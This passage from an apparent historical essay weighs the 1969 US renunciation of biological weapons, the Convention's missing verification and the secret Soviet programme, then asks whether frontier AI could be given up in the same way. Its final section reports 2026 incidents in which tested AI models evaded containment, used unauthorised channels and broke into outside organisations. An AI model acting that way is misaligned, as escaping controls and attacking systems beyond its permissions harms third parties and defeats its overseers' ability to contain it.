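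Chemical weapons provide a rough test, because the United States kept its chemical arsenal and could still bargain with it. The U.S. State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* summarises a 1973 conversation in which a Japanese diplomat noted Soviet reluctance to allow on-site inspections for chemical weapons. The Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections at short notice only in 1987, under Gorbachev. So for eighteen years after renouncing biological weapons, the United States kept a much larger chemical arsenal without obtaining the Soviet agreement to inspections that the renunciation had supposedly thrown away.

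The chemical treaty has included inspectors since it took effect in 1997, and the biological one still has none. This is a fair point in favor of the bargaining argument, because it suggests that patience can work. But waiting would have meant two decades without a ban on possessing biological weapons, and the change of Soviet leader made the difference. American chemical weapons may have encouraged Gorbachev to agree to inspections, but they had not persuaded his predecessors.

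The argument is stronger as an account of American motives. The United States had insisted on effective safeguards in 1952. But a government that has already disarmed can accept a weak treaty, as the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group had pointed out in 1969, and the United States did. Britain had drafted a provision empowering the Secretary-General to investigate alleged use, but it was dropped during the Soviet-American negotiations. Bidgood and Revill quote the historian Nicholas Sims, who thought the superpowers had "rushed" and "gutted" the British text.

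That power would not have found a hidden factory, but it was modest and had already been proposed, and American negotiators gave it up. They may have cared less about it because of the renunciation, or they may have been in a hurry to finish the nuclear agreements. If the United States had kept its arsenal and insisted on inspections, there would most likely have been no treaty in 1972.

Inspections might also have found less than their supporters hoped. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than any state would have granted voluntarily in 1972, yet Iraq did not admit to an offensive biological programme until 1995.

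### Later attempts at verification

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but nobody checks it and many governments have not sent it. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol, an additional treaty that would have required states to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them. It would also have created an organisation to investigate suspected violations.

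The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that a determined cheat could evade it and that it would expose biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. Soviet secrecy had been the obstacle to inspections thirty years earlier, but this time the United States, the first country to renounce the weapons, refused them, partly to protect the defensive research it had kept in 1969. The objection had some force because the ban depends on the purpose of the work. To judge whether a laboratory's work is defensive, an inspector has to learn which threats it is preparing for, and possibly which ones it cannot yet stop.

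In December 2022 the parties set up a working group on strengthening the Convention, with verification among its subjects. In 2026 Bidgood and Revill still described governments as interested in new measures on compliance and verification. UNIDIR held meetings on how scientific advice and practical tools might help strengthen the Convention (Lopez Conte, 2026, *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*). *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, November 2026) argues that new measures have to cover threats to agriculture and equipment, and risks that AI makes possible. Covering more threats may make the Convention more relevant, but it also gives governments more to disagree about.

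Christopher Park, in a contribution to Bidgood and Revill's study, suggested that governments could get around the deadlock by publishing more about their biodefence and their classified biological research without waiting for a treaty. He thought this would carry little risk and be worth more if several countries did it together. Meselson had given similar advice in 1970, when he wanted Fort Detrick to work openly.

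### How many states sought the weapons

The second hope was that fewer governments would want biological weapons. In October 1964, while the American programme was still running, the CIA and other agencies tried to predict how many would. The U.S. State Department's *Likelihood of a Proliferation of BW and CW Capabilities* prints the declassified parts of their forecast, which covered about three years and excluded the Soviet Union and its allies. The agencies thought almost any semi-industrialised country could easily acquire enough for one or two attacks on important targets, but they saw no trend towards the weapons' spread and wrote that it "cannot now be judged likely".

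They gave several reasons for expecting the weapons to spread slowly. A country that armed itself might prompt its neighbours to do the same, and it would then need defences, which would be almost prohibitively expensive if they covered civilians. Most military doctrine was defensive, and nearly everyone found the weapons abhorrent. None of these reasons depended on US renunciation, so if the forecast was sound, the weapons would have spread slowly without it.

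Officials grew less confident soon afterwards. A paper by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, in the State Department's published records, reported increasing signs of a dangerous trend in chemical and biological weapons, particularly in Israel, Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia. The agency worried that American actions might encourage other nations, so this idea, which was behind the renunciation, was circulating in the government before 1969. But the paper treated the two kinds of weapons together, and some of the signs may have concerned gas rather than biological weapons.

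Eleven states had a biological weapons programme at some time between 1946 and 2010, according to Poor Toulabi's *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (2021). He traced allegations about each country to their original source and found that many publications repeated the same few claims, often from governments, until they were accepted as fact. He dated each programme from the decision to start making weapons, or from evidence of such work. He could not determine whether China was a twelfth state. China denies ever having had a programme, while the United States has alleged extensive Chinese activity, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

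The table below splits his dates at the end of 1969. It also includes chemical programmes for comparison, because the United States kept its own and no treaty banned possession of chemical weapons until the 1990s.

| Programme began or restarted | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1969 | Israel, France, Egypt, North Korea | Israel, Egypt, North Korea |
| 1970–2010 | Iraq, Rhodesia, South Africa | Iraq, Chile, Rhodesia, Yugoslavia, Syria, South Africa, Libya, Iran |
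| Date unknown | None | China, India, South Korea, Myanmar |

Four states began biological weapons programmes between 1946 and 1969, and three did between 1970 and 2010, the last being South Africa in 1981. The yearly rate fell by more than half, but with only seven starts the drop could be due to chance. If each start had been equally likely to fall in any year from 1946 to 2010, four or more would have come before 1970 about 23 per cent of the time.

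The number of biological weapons programmes running at once hardly changed. In 1969 the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada, Egypt, Israel and North Korea had one. Canada ended its programme that year and the United States by 1972, which left four. Iraq and South Africa brought the total back to six by 1990, and it fell back to four by 2010. Canada, Egypt and Israel had programmes in 1969 despite the belief at the time that the United States was the only non-communist country with one.

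Two American allies gave up biological weapons before Nixon did. France stopped work on them in 1967, and Britain stopped in the 1950s, when it could have gone on to build strategic weapons. The two countries may have reached the same judgement as Nixon about the weapons' usefulness, or relied on the United States to have them.

Other counts would reverse the result. Poor Toulabi reprinted a dataset by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang in which two states began biological programmes between 1946 and 1969 and eleven began between 1970 and 2000. He rejected nine of those eleven. The dataset gives 1988 as the starting year for five of the nine, including Bulgaria, Libya and Vietnam, probably because a list of suspected programmes was published that year. British and American experts who inspected Libya after 2003 found that the biological programme Western governments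 had long suspected did not exist.

American officials made similar mistakes. According to an account published by ATSU, an American health sciences university, US officials said that four states had offensive programmes when the Convention opened and ten had them by 1989. The account's list of the ten includes China twice, so it contains only nine states. Poor Toulabi found no programme in three of them, Libya, Syria and Iran. The list also omits South Africa, which by his dates had been armed for five years. Suspicion is therefore a poor measure, because it can include states without programmes and miss states that have them. His own count could also be missing a programme nobody has discovered.

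### Iraq and South Africa

The states that sought biological weapons after 1969 had little reason to care how the United States had judged such weapons. The white-minority governments of Rhodesia and South Africa wanted poisons for assassination, sabotage and war against guerrillas. Their operatives contaminated food and clothing meant for African nationalist fighters. Nixon's advisers had judged biological weapons by their value in a war between great powers, not by their usefulness for killing a political opponent.

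Iraqi officials later said they had wanted a stopgap deterrent because a nuclear weapon would take so long to build. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Meselson had thought biological weapons might have advantages for such countries.

Iraq's biological weapons programme supports another of his claims, that small states would struggle to make reliable biological weapons without a great deal of testing. The programme employed about 100 people. Around the time Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it filled 200 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Poor Toulabi considered this stockpile barely significant militarily and badly suited to spreading the agents. By contrast, Iraq made about 130,000 chemical munitions and used over 101,000 of them.

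The Convention did not stop South Africa or Iraq from developing biological weapons. South Africa ratified it in 1975 and began its programme six years later. Iraq signed in 1972 but did not ratify until 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War.

The Convention's membership has grown steadily. As of April 2026, NTI listed 190 states that had ratified it, four that had only signed and five that had done neither. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* reported that, as of August 2024, Egypt had signed but not ratified and Israel had not signed. Egypt and Israel are two of the four countries whose programmes Poor Toulabi recorded as continuing past 2010. The other two, Russia and North Korea, are parties. Membership is therefore a weak guide to which states have biological weapons, although most of the 190 have never been credibly accused of wanting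 them.

### What would have happened otherwise

If the American renunciation worked, it influenced governments that considered biological weapons and decided against them, and such decisions seldom leave much of a record. Iraq and South Africa are the wrong cases for measuring its effect because both pursued the weapons.

Chemical weapons are the nearest thing to a comparison group. The number of new chemical programmes rose from three before 1970 to eight afterwards, while the number of new biological ones fell from four to three. If biological programmes had grown in the same proportion, about eleven states would have started one after 1969. This estimate is sensitive to four chemical programmes whose start dates are unknown. If, as Poor Toulabi thinks likely, China, India and South Korea began theirs before 1970 and Myanmar began in the 1980s, the same calculation gives six, which is still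 twice the actual number.

All three new biological states also sought chemical weapons. Chile, Yugoslavia, Syria, Libya and Iran sought chemical weapons but, on his evidence, never biological ones, even though they were willing to build a weapon most of the world condemned and had at least some of the chemists and factories they needed.

The difference cannot all be due to Nixon. Iraq showed in the 1980s that gas was useful on the battlefield, and Iran began its own chemical programme while Iraq was attacking it. Nobody showed the same for biological weapons. The renunciation and the Convention also came so close together that dates alone cannot separate their effects. Biological weapons may also have seemed too slow and difficult, but that was equally true before 1970, and four states still began programmes then.

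Government records from those five countries would help most. If Yugoslav or Libyan officials rejected biological weapons because the Americans had found them useless, or because a treaty now banned them, that would be direct evidence for the argument Meselson made in 1969. If they rejected the weapons because their own scientists could not make them work, or never discussed them, that would count against his argument. Canadian records from 1969 would also be useful, since Canada ended its programme that year and its officials presumably wrote down why.

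Until such evidence appears, it is reasonable to believe that the renunciation and the Convention together discouraged a few governments. The comparison with chemical weapons supports this view, and the record contains no evidence that American disarmament made any small state want biological weapons more.

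## The secret Soviet programme and what it shows about renouncing first

The Soviet Union signed the Convention in April 1972, a few months after its leaders had secretly approved a large expansion of their biological weapons programme. They ran that programme in breach of the treaty until the country collapsed. This is the obvious objection to Nixon's decision to disarm first. Its strength depends on why Soviet leaders expanded the programme and whether keeping American biological weapons would have stopped them.

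### A programme older than the American one

Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed its former scientists and published a long history in 2012. The Russian government still keeps the official records secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the start of Soviet work to a secret decree in 1928, more than a decade before the American programme began. In February 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced that if enemies used gas or germs, his country was "fully prepared" to use them too. Civilian leaders in the Kremlin thought this a gross indiscretion, because they wanted people to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons.

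The programme grew after the Second World War. Soviet troops had captured scientists from Japan's biological warfare unit in Manchuria, and Soviet leaders learned of the joint American, British and Canadian work. They could also read an article and a book on biological warfare by Theodor Rosebury, an American who had worked in the wartime programme. Some former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Rosebury's writings were the main reason their government expanded the programme in the 1950s.

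By the late 1960s the programme had stalled. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, and the state suppressed the teaching of genetics until 1964. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, claimed that the military command had considered closing it.

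At least one Soviet decision, however, was a response to the American programme. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former intelligence analyst, found an index entry for a top-secret decree of August 1967, which reviewed the evidence of a large American programme in chemical and biological warfare and called for Soviet preparations to match. He could not obtain the decree. The American programme was real in 1967, so Soviet leaders could believe in it without being deceived.

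In 1969 the Soviet programme, like the American one, was long established and small beside the nuclear forces, and many of the generals it was supposed to serve doubted its value. Nixon closed the American programme, but Brezhnev's government decided to modernise the Soviet one.

### Biopreparat

*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's 2014 statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives, says that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the expansion at the very end of 1971. Zilinskas dates the approval to between 1969 and 1971. By either date, Soviet leaders had chosen to expand the programme before they signed the treaty.

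The Soviet programme aimed to use genetic engineering, which Western scientists were then inventing, to make better weapons than those found in nature. A secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise but answered to a directorate of the army's General Staff. The cover was believable because the country already had a large civilian industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements. A second edict, in 1974, promoted the same science for medicine, farming and industry. According to Zilinskas, the government classified the biological weapons programme more highly than its nuclear weapons because only the biological work was about to become illegal.

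Estimates of the Soviet programme's size vary with what the author counts. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 sites for research, development and production, divided among Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, plus a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. In *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology), Tucker counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. Tucker and Vogel count more than a hundred facilities and tens of thousands of scientists and technicians, but their figures include the chemical weapons programme.

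At least seven or eight of the plants were in reserve. Leitenberg says that if a major war with the United States seemed likely, they could together have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of receiving the order. The United States had relied on a single plant, at Pine Bluff.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. The Soviet army had a biological weapons plant there, inside a walled district called Compound 19. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The US government suspected an accident at the plant and asked for an explanation in 1980, but it could not send inspectors.

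The official story could have been true, because people do catch anthrax from infected livestock. Meselson, who had argued hard for the renunciation, discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in the 1980s and found their account plausible. He later led the team that showed it was false.

The team went to Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and again in 1993. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers reconstructed the outbreak from an official list of the dead, gravestones, and interviews with survivors and victims' families. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept notes and tissue from 42 autopsies. The tissue indicated that the victims had breathed in the bacteria, which eating bad meat would not explain.

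The researchers identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died, and mapped where they had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow strip running from the military compound to the city's southern edge, about four kilometres away. Farther out, sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the compound. The researchers found from weather records that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, shortly before people fell ill. They concluded in a 1994 paper in *Science* that the anthrax had come from the compound.

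If contaminated meat had been the cause, the cases would have been spread around the city, following the shops and kitchens that handled it. Meat is very unlikely to have produced a straight line of cases downwind of an army laboratory. The study was less useful for judging the laboratory's purpose, since the Convention permits defensive work with anthrax. Western governments needed people who had worked inside to tell them what it was for.

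### The defectors and the denials

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described a programme far larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal papers on how Soviet officials reacted. In December 1989 they decided to keep saying that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the accident was under investigation, and perhaps exchanging some information. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, replied that there had been no accident, and that an exchange would contradict every Soviet statement that the country had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew its wording the next day.

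The British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May 1990. Three days later Secretary of State James Baker raised the subject with Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, as they drove to a monastery at Zagorsk. The Soviet army's institute for virus weapons was near the town. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true. Baker gave him another paper in July, and Shevardnadze's talking points for their August meeting included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

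By Leitenberg's count, senior American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. He is certain from the Politburo's papers that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme while denying it. Hoffman is more cautious about what Gorbachev knew before May 1990, and points out that Soviet officials also lied to each other and to Gorbachev. The Soviet Union let British and American experts into some of the sites in January 1991, and they left more suspicious than before.

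Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account than Pasechnik could. He is not reliable on every point. He described biological warheads for intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had any.

That same year Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted under American pressure that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, which had continued until March 1992. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their jobs. After more defectors reported that the work was continuing, Russia signed a statement with the United States and Britain in September 1992, promising them access to its military biological facilities. Russian negotiators argued over the terms from 1993 to 1996, and the talks ended without inspections of the main military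 laboratories.

Western governments had more success when they paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, and the aid gave them access to check the results. Three Defence Ministry laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. The Federation of American Scientists' summary, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas calling the position "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", since nobody outside knows what those laboratories do.

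Russia has since withdrawn Yeltsin's admission. Its official position under Vladimir Putin is that the Soviet Union did only the defensive research that the Convention allows. In its annual compliance report that April, the State Department (2025) warned that Russian research raised concerns about adherence to the Convention, according to The Washington Times (2025). In its 2022 report, the department had stated outright that Russia had an offensive programme and was violating the Convention. Outsiders cannot check the evidence for either charge, and the closed laboratories would look the same from outside whether the charges were true or false.

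### Whether Soviet leaders thought the renunciation was a hoax

The explanation most favourable to the Soviet Union is that its leaders thought the Americans were cheating. Every former scientist from the secret laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had sat through briefings where KGB officers said that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to as well. The officers usually claimed that Nixon had closed the military laboratories and moved the work to universities and drug companies.

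A suspicious reader could find support for it. Nixon had kept a defensive programme that permitted some research into offensive aspects. Wampler adds that a retired American general boasted in 1964 that biological weapons could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. He also suggests that the CIA's illegal store of agents and toxins helped motivate the Soviet programme. But the store became public in 1975, so unless Soviet spies had learned of it earlier, it can have affected only the programme's later years.

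The United States tried to prove that it had disarmed. In August 1972 it showed the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, around former weapons buildings that were to become cancer laboratories, but he complained that the visit was superficial. The visit is a fair example of what Bidgood and Revill advise, which is that governments should demonstrate publicly that they have carried out a unilateral step, whether or not anyone believes them. It also came too late to influence the decision of 1971.

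Zilinskas doubts that the men at the top were deceived. He thinks the heads of the KGB and military intelligence would have seen the raw reports and known that the American programme was over. They may not have passed this on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped the generals get money for weapons they wanted.

Honest suspicion also explains the start of the expansion better than it explains the next twenty years. Suppose a Soviet analyst in 1969 thought it 80 per cent likely that the Americans had kept a secret programme, and his colleagues had a 10 per cent chance each year of finding such a programme if it existed. After two years without a discovery, he should still have put the likelihood at 76 per cent, but after twenty years he should have put it at 33 per cent. Leitenberg says that Soviet intelligence never found the American programme that the Soviet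 one was supposed to be matching, yet the Soviet programme kept growing through the 1980s.

### American deception

Some of the false reports came from the United States. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union misleading information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they also used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States had secretly kept an offensive biological programme, contrary to what the President had just announced. According to Leitenberg, other agencies did not know about this. The National Security Council and the CIA found out early in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

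Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. The channel he described was Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence who worked for the Americans. Ramsay, in *Cold War Stories*, relayed a report that Garthoff had made a similar suggestion at a conference, this time about an operation in which an American sergeant named Cassidy posed as a traitor for two decades. That operation mainly concerned nerve gas, and Garthoff said only that it might have spurred Soviet work on chemical and biological agents.

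Leitenberg and Zilinskas have not always described the deception's effects in the same way. Their 2012 history called the deception "a horrendous mistake", and a passage quoted in the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) suggests that it may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress he had concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty.

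These statements are compatible, since false reports might have enlarged one part of a programme that Soviet leaders had other reasons to approve. Leitenberg notes that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the American messages, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, and officials arguing about how to answer James Baker had little reason to discuss what a spy had told them in 1970.

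The messages could plausibly have had some effect, because they reached Moscow between November 1969 and mid-1971, just when Soviet leaders were deciding. If they did any harm, the deception was to blame, since Nixon could have renounced biological weapons without anyone telling the Soviet Union that he was lying. A government that wants its restraint to persuade a rival has to make sure its own agencies don't contradict it.

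### The prospect of a monopoly

An article in the New York Review of Books gives the explanation most damaging to Nixon. According to the article, Soviet leaders believed his renunciation, saw that a treaty would leave them as the only power with biological weapons, and took the opportunity. In this account, they told their scientists that the United States was using the Convention as a cover, to make them work harder.

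If this is right, the renunciation made the Soviet programme more attractive by removing the competition. Zilinskas's reconstruction of the military case for the programme partly supports this. He argues that Soviet planners valued weapons their enemies did not know about and could not defend against, which would give them technological surprise in a war. The secrecy also meant that the Soviet Union could not use the weapons as a deterrent, since it denied having them.

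There are reasons to doubt that monopoly was the main motive. Soviet diplomats opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons for sixteen months after Nixon's announcement, which would be odd if their government saw a chance to gain a monopoly. That motive also does not explain the Soviet interest in China as a target. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked how the army meant to use the weapons, many of the scientists named China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and Soviet planners worried about China's huge population, as they would have done whether or not the United States kept its biological weapons.

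No document shows a Soviet leader reasoning about a monopoly. Historians have inferred that motive from the outcome, but a government that began cheating gradually, without that aim, would have ended up with the same monopoly.

### The scientists and the generals

The best-supported explanation starts with Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist and rising member of the Academy of Sciences who wanted money for biology. He knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's. He became one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, and impressed Brezhnev. According to Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 that the country had to apply the new biotechnology to weapons, and modelled his letter on one that a physicist had sent Stalin about the atomic bomb.

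Ovchinnikov supposedly said that nobody on the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is not sure he did. Several of the scientists thought Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological weapons and used them as a way to gain political power and fund the colleagues he favoured.

He needed a partner in the army, because Brezhnev disliked military questions and left them largely to the Defence Ministry. General Yefim Smirnov, a doctor who had run the biological programme since the 1950s, faced criticism from officers who thought the programme useless. Nixon's decision may have helped those officers for a time, since the Americans had reached the same conclusion. Smirnov probably answered that the Americans had lied and were already using genetic engineering to make new weapons.

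Zilinskas cites two articles that might have helped him. In 1970 a US Army journal published speculation about weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, and in 1977 two retired Soviet generals wrote about American work on "genetic weapons". The second article could not have influenced the decision, because it appeared six years later.

Brezhnev may have had a political reason to agree to the secret programme. He was improving relations with the United States despite opposition at home, and he reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the country would take Western credits and technology while continuing "massive military programs". Zilinskas suggests that a secret weapons programme would have shown the doubters that he meant to continue the military programmes.

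This account is obviously biased, because it comes mostly from scientists, who lacked the clearance to know what the Politburo discussed and may have overrated scientists' role. Pasechnik had not read Ovchinnikov's letter and was repeating what friends told him. Even so, the former weapons scientists nearly all agreed that Ovchinnikov's influence was decisive, and the account explains better than the hoax or the monopoly why the expansion came when genetic engineering did.

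Meselson had argued that a nuclear power had no use for biological weapons. Much of the Soviet high command shared this view, but lost the argument to people who wanted funding for their institutes. The size of the Soviet programme is therefore weaker evidence against Meselson's view than it seems.

### Whether American weapons would have prevented it

The renunciation did not cause the Soviet programme, which was already 41 years old when Nixon made his announcement, but could at most have enlarged it. An official in 1969 who wanted to keep the American weapons would have had to believe that they would make Ovchinnikov's case harder to sell, and they would more likely have made it easier. He and Smirnov had to persuade sceptical generals that the United States was secretly continuing a programme it had closed. If the programme at Fort Detrick had still been running openly, they would not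 have needed to. Soviet leaders had already responded to an active American programme with the decree of 1967.

Continued American research would also have given the Soviets more to copy. Leitenberg found that virtually every line of work in the later Soviet programme followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969. He also believes that the Soviet Union obtained and copied details of American munitions that the Defense Department had carelessly published in 1962 and 1972. Meselson had warned in 1969 that other countries copy the great powers. He was thinking of small states, but the Soviet Union turned out to make the most use of American research.

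One argument for keeping the American arsenal is that it might have deterred a Soviet biological attack even if it failed to stop the Soviet programme. Zilinskas pieced together scenarios for Soviet use from the scientists' guesses, though no Soviet war plan has come to light to confirm them. In an all-out nuclear war, according to these scenarios, the Soviet Union would have used biological weapons against the survivors. A threat of American biological retaliation would have meant little to leaders who had already accepted the destruction of their cities. It is also unclear how the Soviets would have delivered the weapons, since Leitenberg found that their delivery systems could not reach the continental United States.

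Wheeler's case for retaliation in kind looks strongest in a more limited war in Europe. Soviet forces might have used biological weapons against ports, airfields and supply depots. Zilinskas thinks they would have chosen targets away from cities to reduce the risk of a nuclear reply, which would mean Soviet planners took that risk seriously. They might also have thought they could keep an attack just below the level that would provoke a nuclear reply. To deter such an attack with biological weapons, Nixon would have needed a much larger biological force than he had in 1969, against an enemy whose programme his intelligence agencies could not find.

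As in the earlier two-by-two comparison, the question is how much American biological weapons would have reduced the danger from a Soviet arsenal. The record since 1969 gives no reason to think they would have reduced it much. The secrecy of the Soviet programme even helped the American policy in one respect, because no smaller state could cite the Soviet Union as a precedent while it denied having biological weapons.

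### The damage

The programme killed Soviet citizens, including at least 66 in an accident in Sverdlovsk. Zilinskas also writes that smallpox escaped from an open-air test at the Aral Sea site, infected a scientist on a passing research ship and spread to eleven others, five of whom died. He dates this to 1972, while other accounts give 1971 and report three deaths. Both accidents happened at sites that had opened before Nixon's decision, so they might have happened even if the programme had not expanded.

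No evidence has emerged that the Soviet Union used the new weapons in war, and Leitenberg concluded that virtually no materials or expertise had spread from the programme to other countries. This was partly luck, since thousands of weapons scientists were suddenly short of work in the 1990s, though Western governments paid to keep them employed at home. The programme damaged the Convention because a state that had helped to write it had broken it from the start, and no one was punished.

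The greatest harm, and the hardest to measure, was the danger to NATO soldiers and European civilians, who lived for about fifteen years with a threat that their governments badly underestimated and had not prepared for. A small chance of a war in which the Soviet Union used these weapons could outweigh all the deaths that did occur. Better intelligence and defences would have reduced that danger. Keeping American anthrax weapons might have reduced it a little, if Soviet leaders feared them more than they feared American missiles.

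### Why Washington never went back

Tucker and Mahan observed that American suspicions of Soviet cheating never led the United States to reverse the renunciation. This supports Nixon's decision. If his advisers had been wrong about the weapons' value, a later president who thought the Soviet Union was violating the Convention would probably have wanted them back, and could have withdrawn from the Convention on three months' notice.

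The strongest objection is that American restraint reflected ignorance and then good luck, because these presidents did not know the scale of the Soviet programme. Until Pasechnik defected, US evidence consisted of an anthrax outbreak, some satellite photographs and a few informants' reports. The United States never had to decide whether to live without biological weapons while knowing that its rival had dozens of sites and plants ready to make thousands of tons of agent. By the time it knew, the Berlin Wall had fallen and the Soviet Union was breaking up, so diplomacy was an easier answer than rearmament.

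The objection is right about the scale, but Washington knew enough that the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the Convention in 1984. The administration was willing to match Soviet weapons, and it fought Congress for years to resume making chemical ones. Yet it spent more on biological defence and did not ask for biological weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because a treaty already banned possession of biological weapons but not yet of chemical ones, and leaving the Convention would have angered allies. Still, these officials believed the Soviet Union had a dangerous biological arsenal and did not think an American one was the remedy, though no war came to test that judgement.

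## Whether frontier AI could be given up as biological weapons were

American presidents never tried to bring back biological weapons, because they had more effective ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no party has ever used the Convention's right to withdraw. This does not prove that every party was content with the ban, since the Soviet Union stayed in and cheated. But governments do leave treaties that ban things they want. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 because it wanted to build them.

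Whether a country could renounce frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building the next ones, depends first on how much it would lose by doing so. Writers who compare AI with biological weapons have mostly focused on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Emilia Javorsky, in *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, praised the superpowers for treating an "uncontrollable, yet highly accessible" technology as a threat to humanity and not as a way to win an arms race. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied the Convention alongside four other agreements and thought that AI's potential strategic value would probably make verification necessary. Neither work is about Nixon's earlier decision to renounce the weapons unilaterally, so any lesson from that decision for AI is an inference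 from the 1969 record.

### Systems their owners may not control

Nixon called the consequences of biological weapons "potentially uncontrollable". Campaigners against frontier AI fear the same of superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Engineers train modern AI systems with an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers or more, rather than writing their behaviour line by line. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that, as a result, nobody can say with certainty how a system will act in situations unlike its training. If they are right, the first superintelligence might harm the country that built it before it harmed any other.

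*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that a country that understood the danger of superintelligence would have no incentive to rush ahead. It gives the example of North Korea, which it says built nuclear weapons but has not used them because it knows nobody would win. The example is weak because North Korea refrained from using its weapons, whereas the danger from superintelligence would begin with building it. A government can own a nuclear missile for decades without harm, so nuclear history offers little evidence that governments will refuse to build something dangerous.

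In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of several of its own models while testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible.

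OpenAI missed chances to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. The behaviour that led to it emerged more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI concluded that alignment (the effort to make a system do what its developer intends) was as much at fault as security.

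Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. At the end of July it disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of systems they are still testing, and that the owner's network may be among the first things damaged. They are much weaker evidence that a future system would escape permanently. OpenAI had told the models to hack and had lowered their safeguards, so a critic could fairly say that OpenAI needed a better test environment rather than a renunciation. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". A Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, said the agent had not been trying to break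 things, but this is only mildly reassuring because anthrax also does harm without malice.

The record also gives reason to doubt that states will give up a weapon just because it endangers them. Nerve agent had killed sheep in Utah and leaked on Okinawa, but Nixon kept it because the generals valued it. The Soviet Union kept making biological weapons after its own anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Meselson's warning that field tests might create a worse disease helped the case for renunciation, but it was persuasive partly because the weapons seemed to offer so little benefit.

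### What an owner would lose

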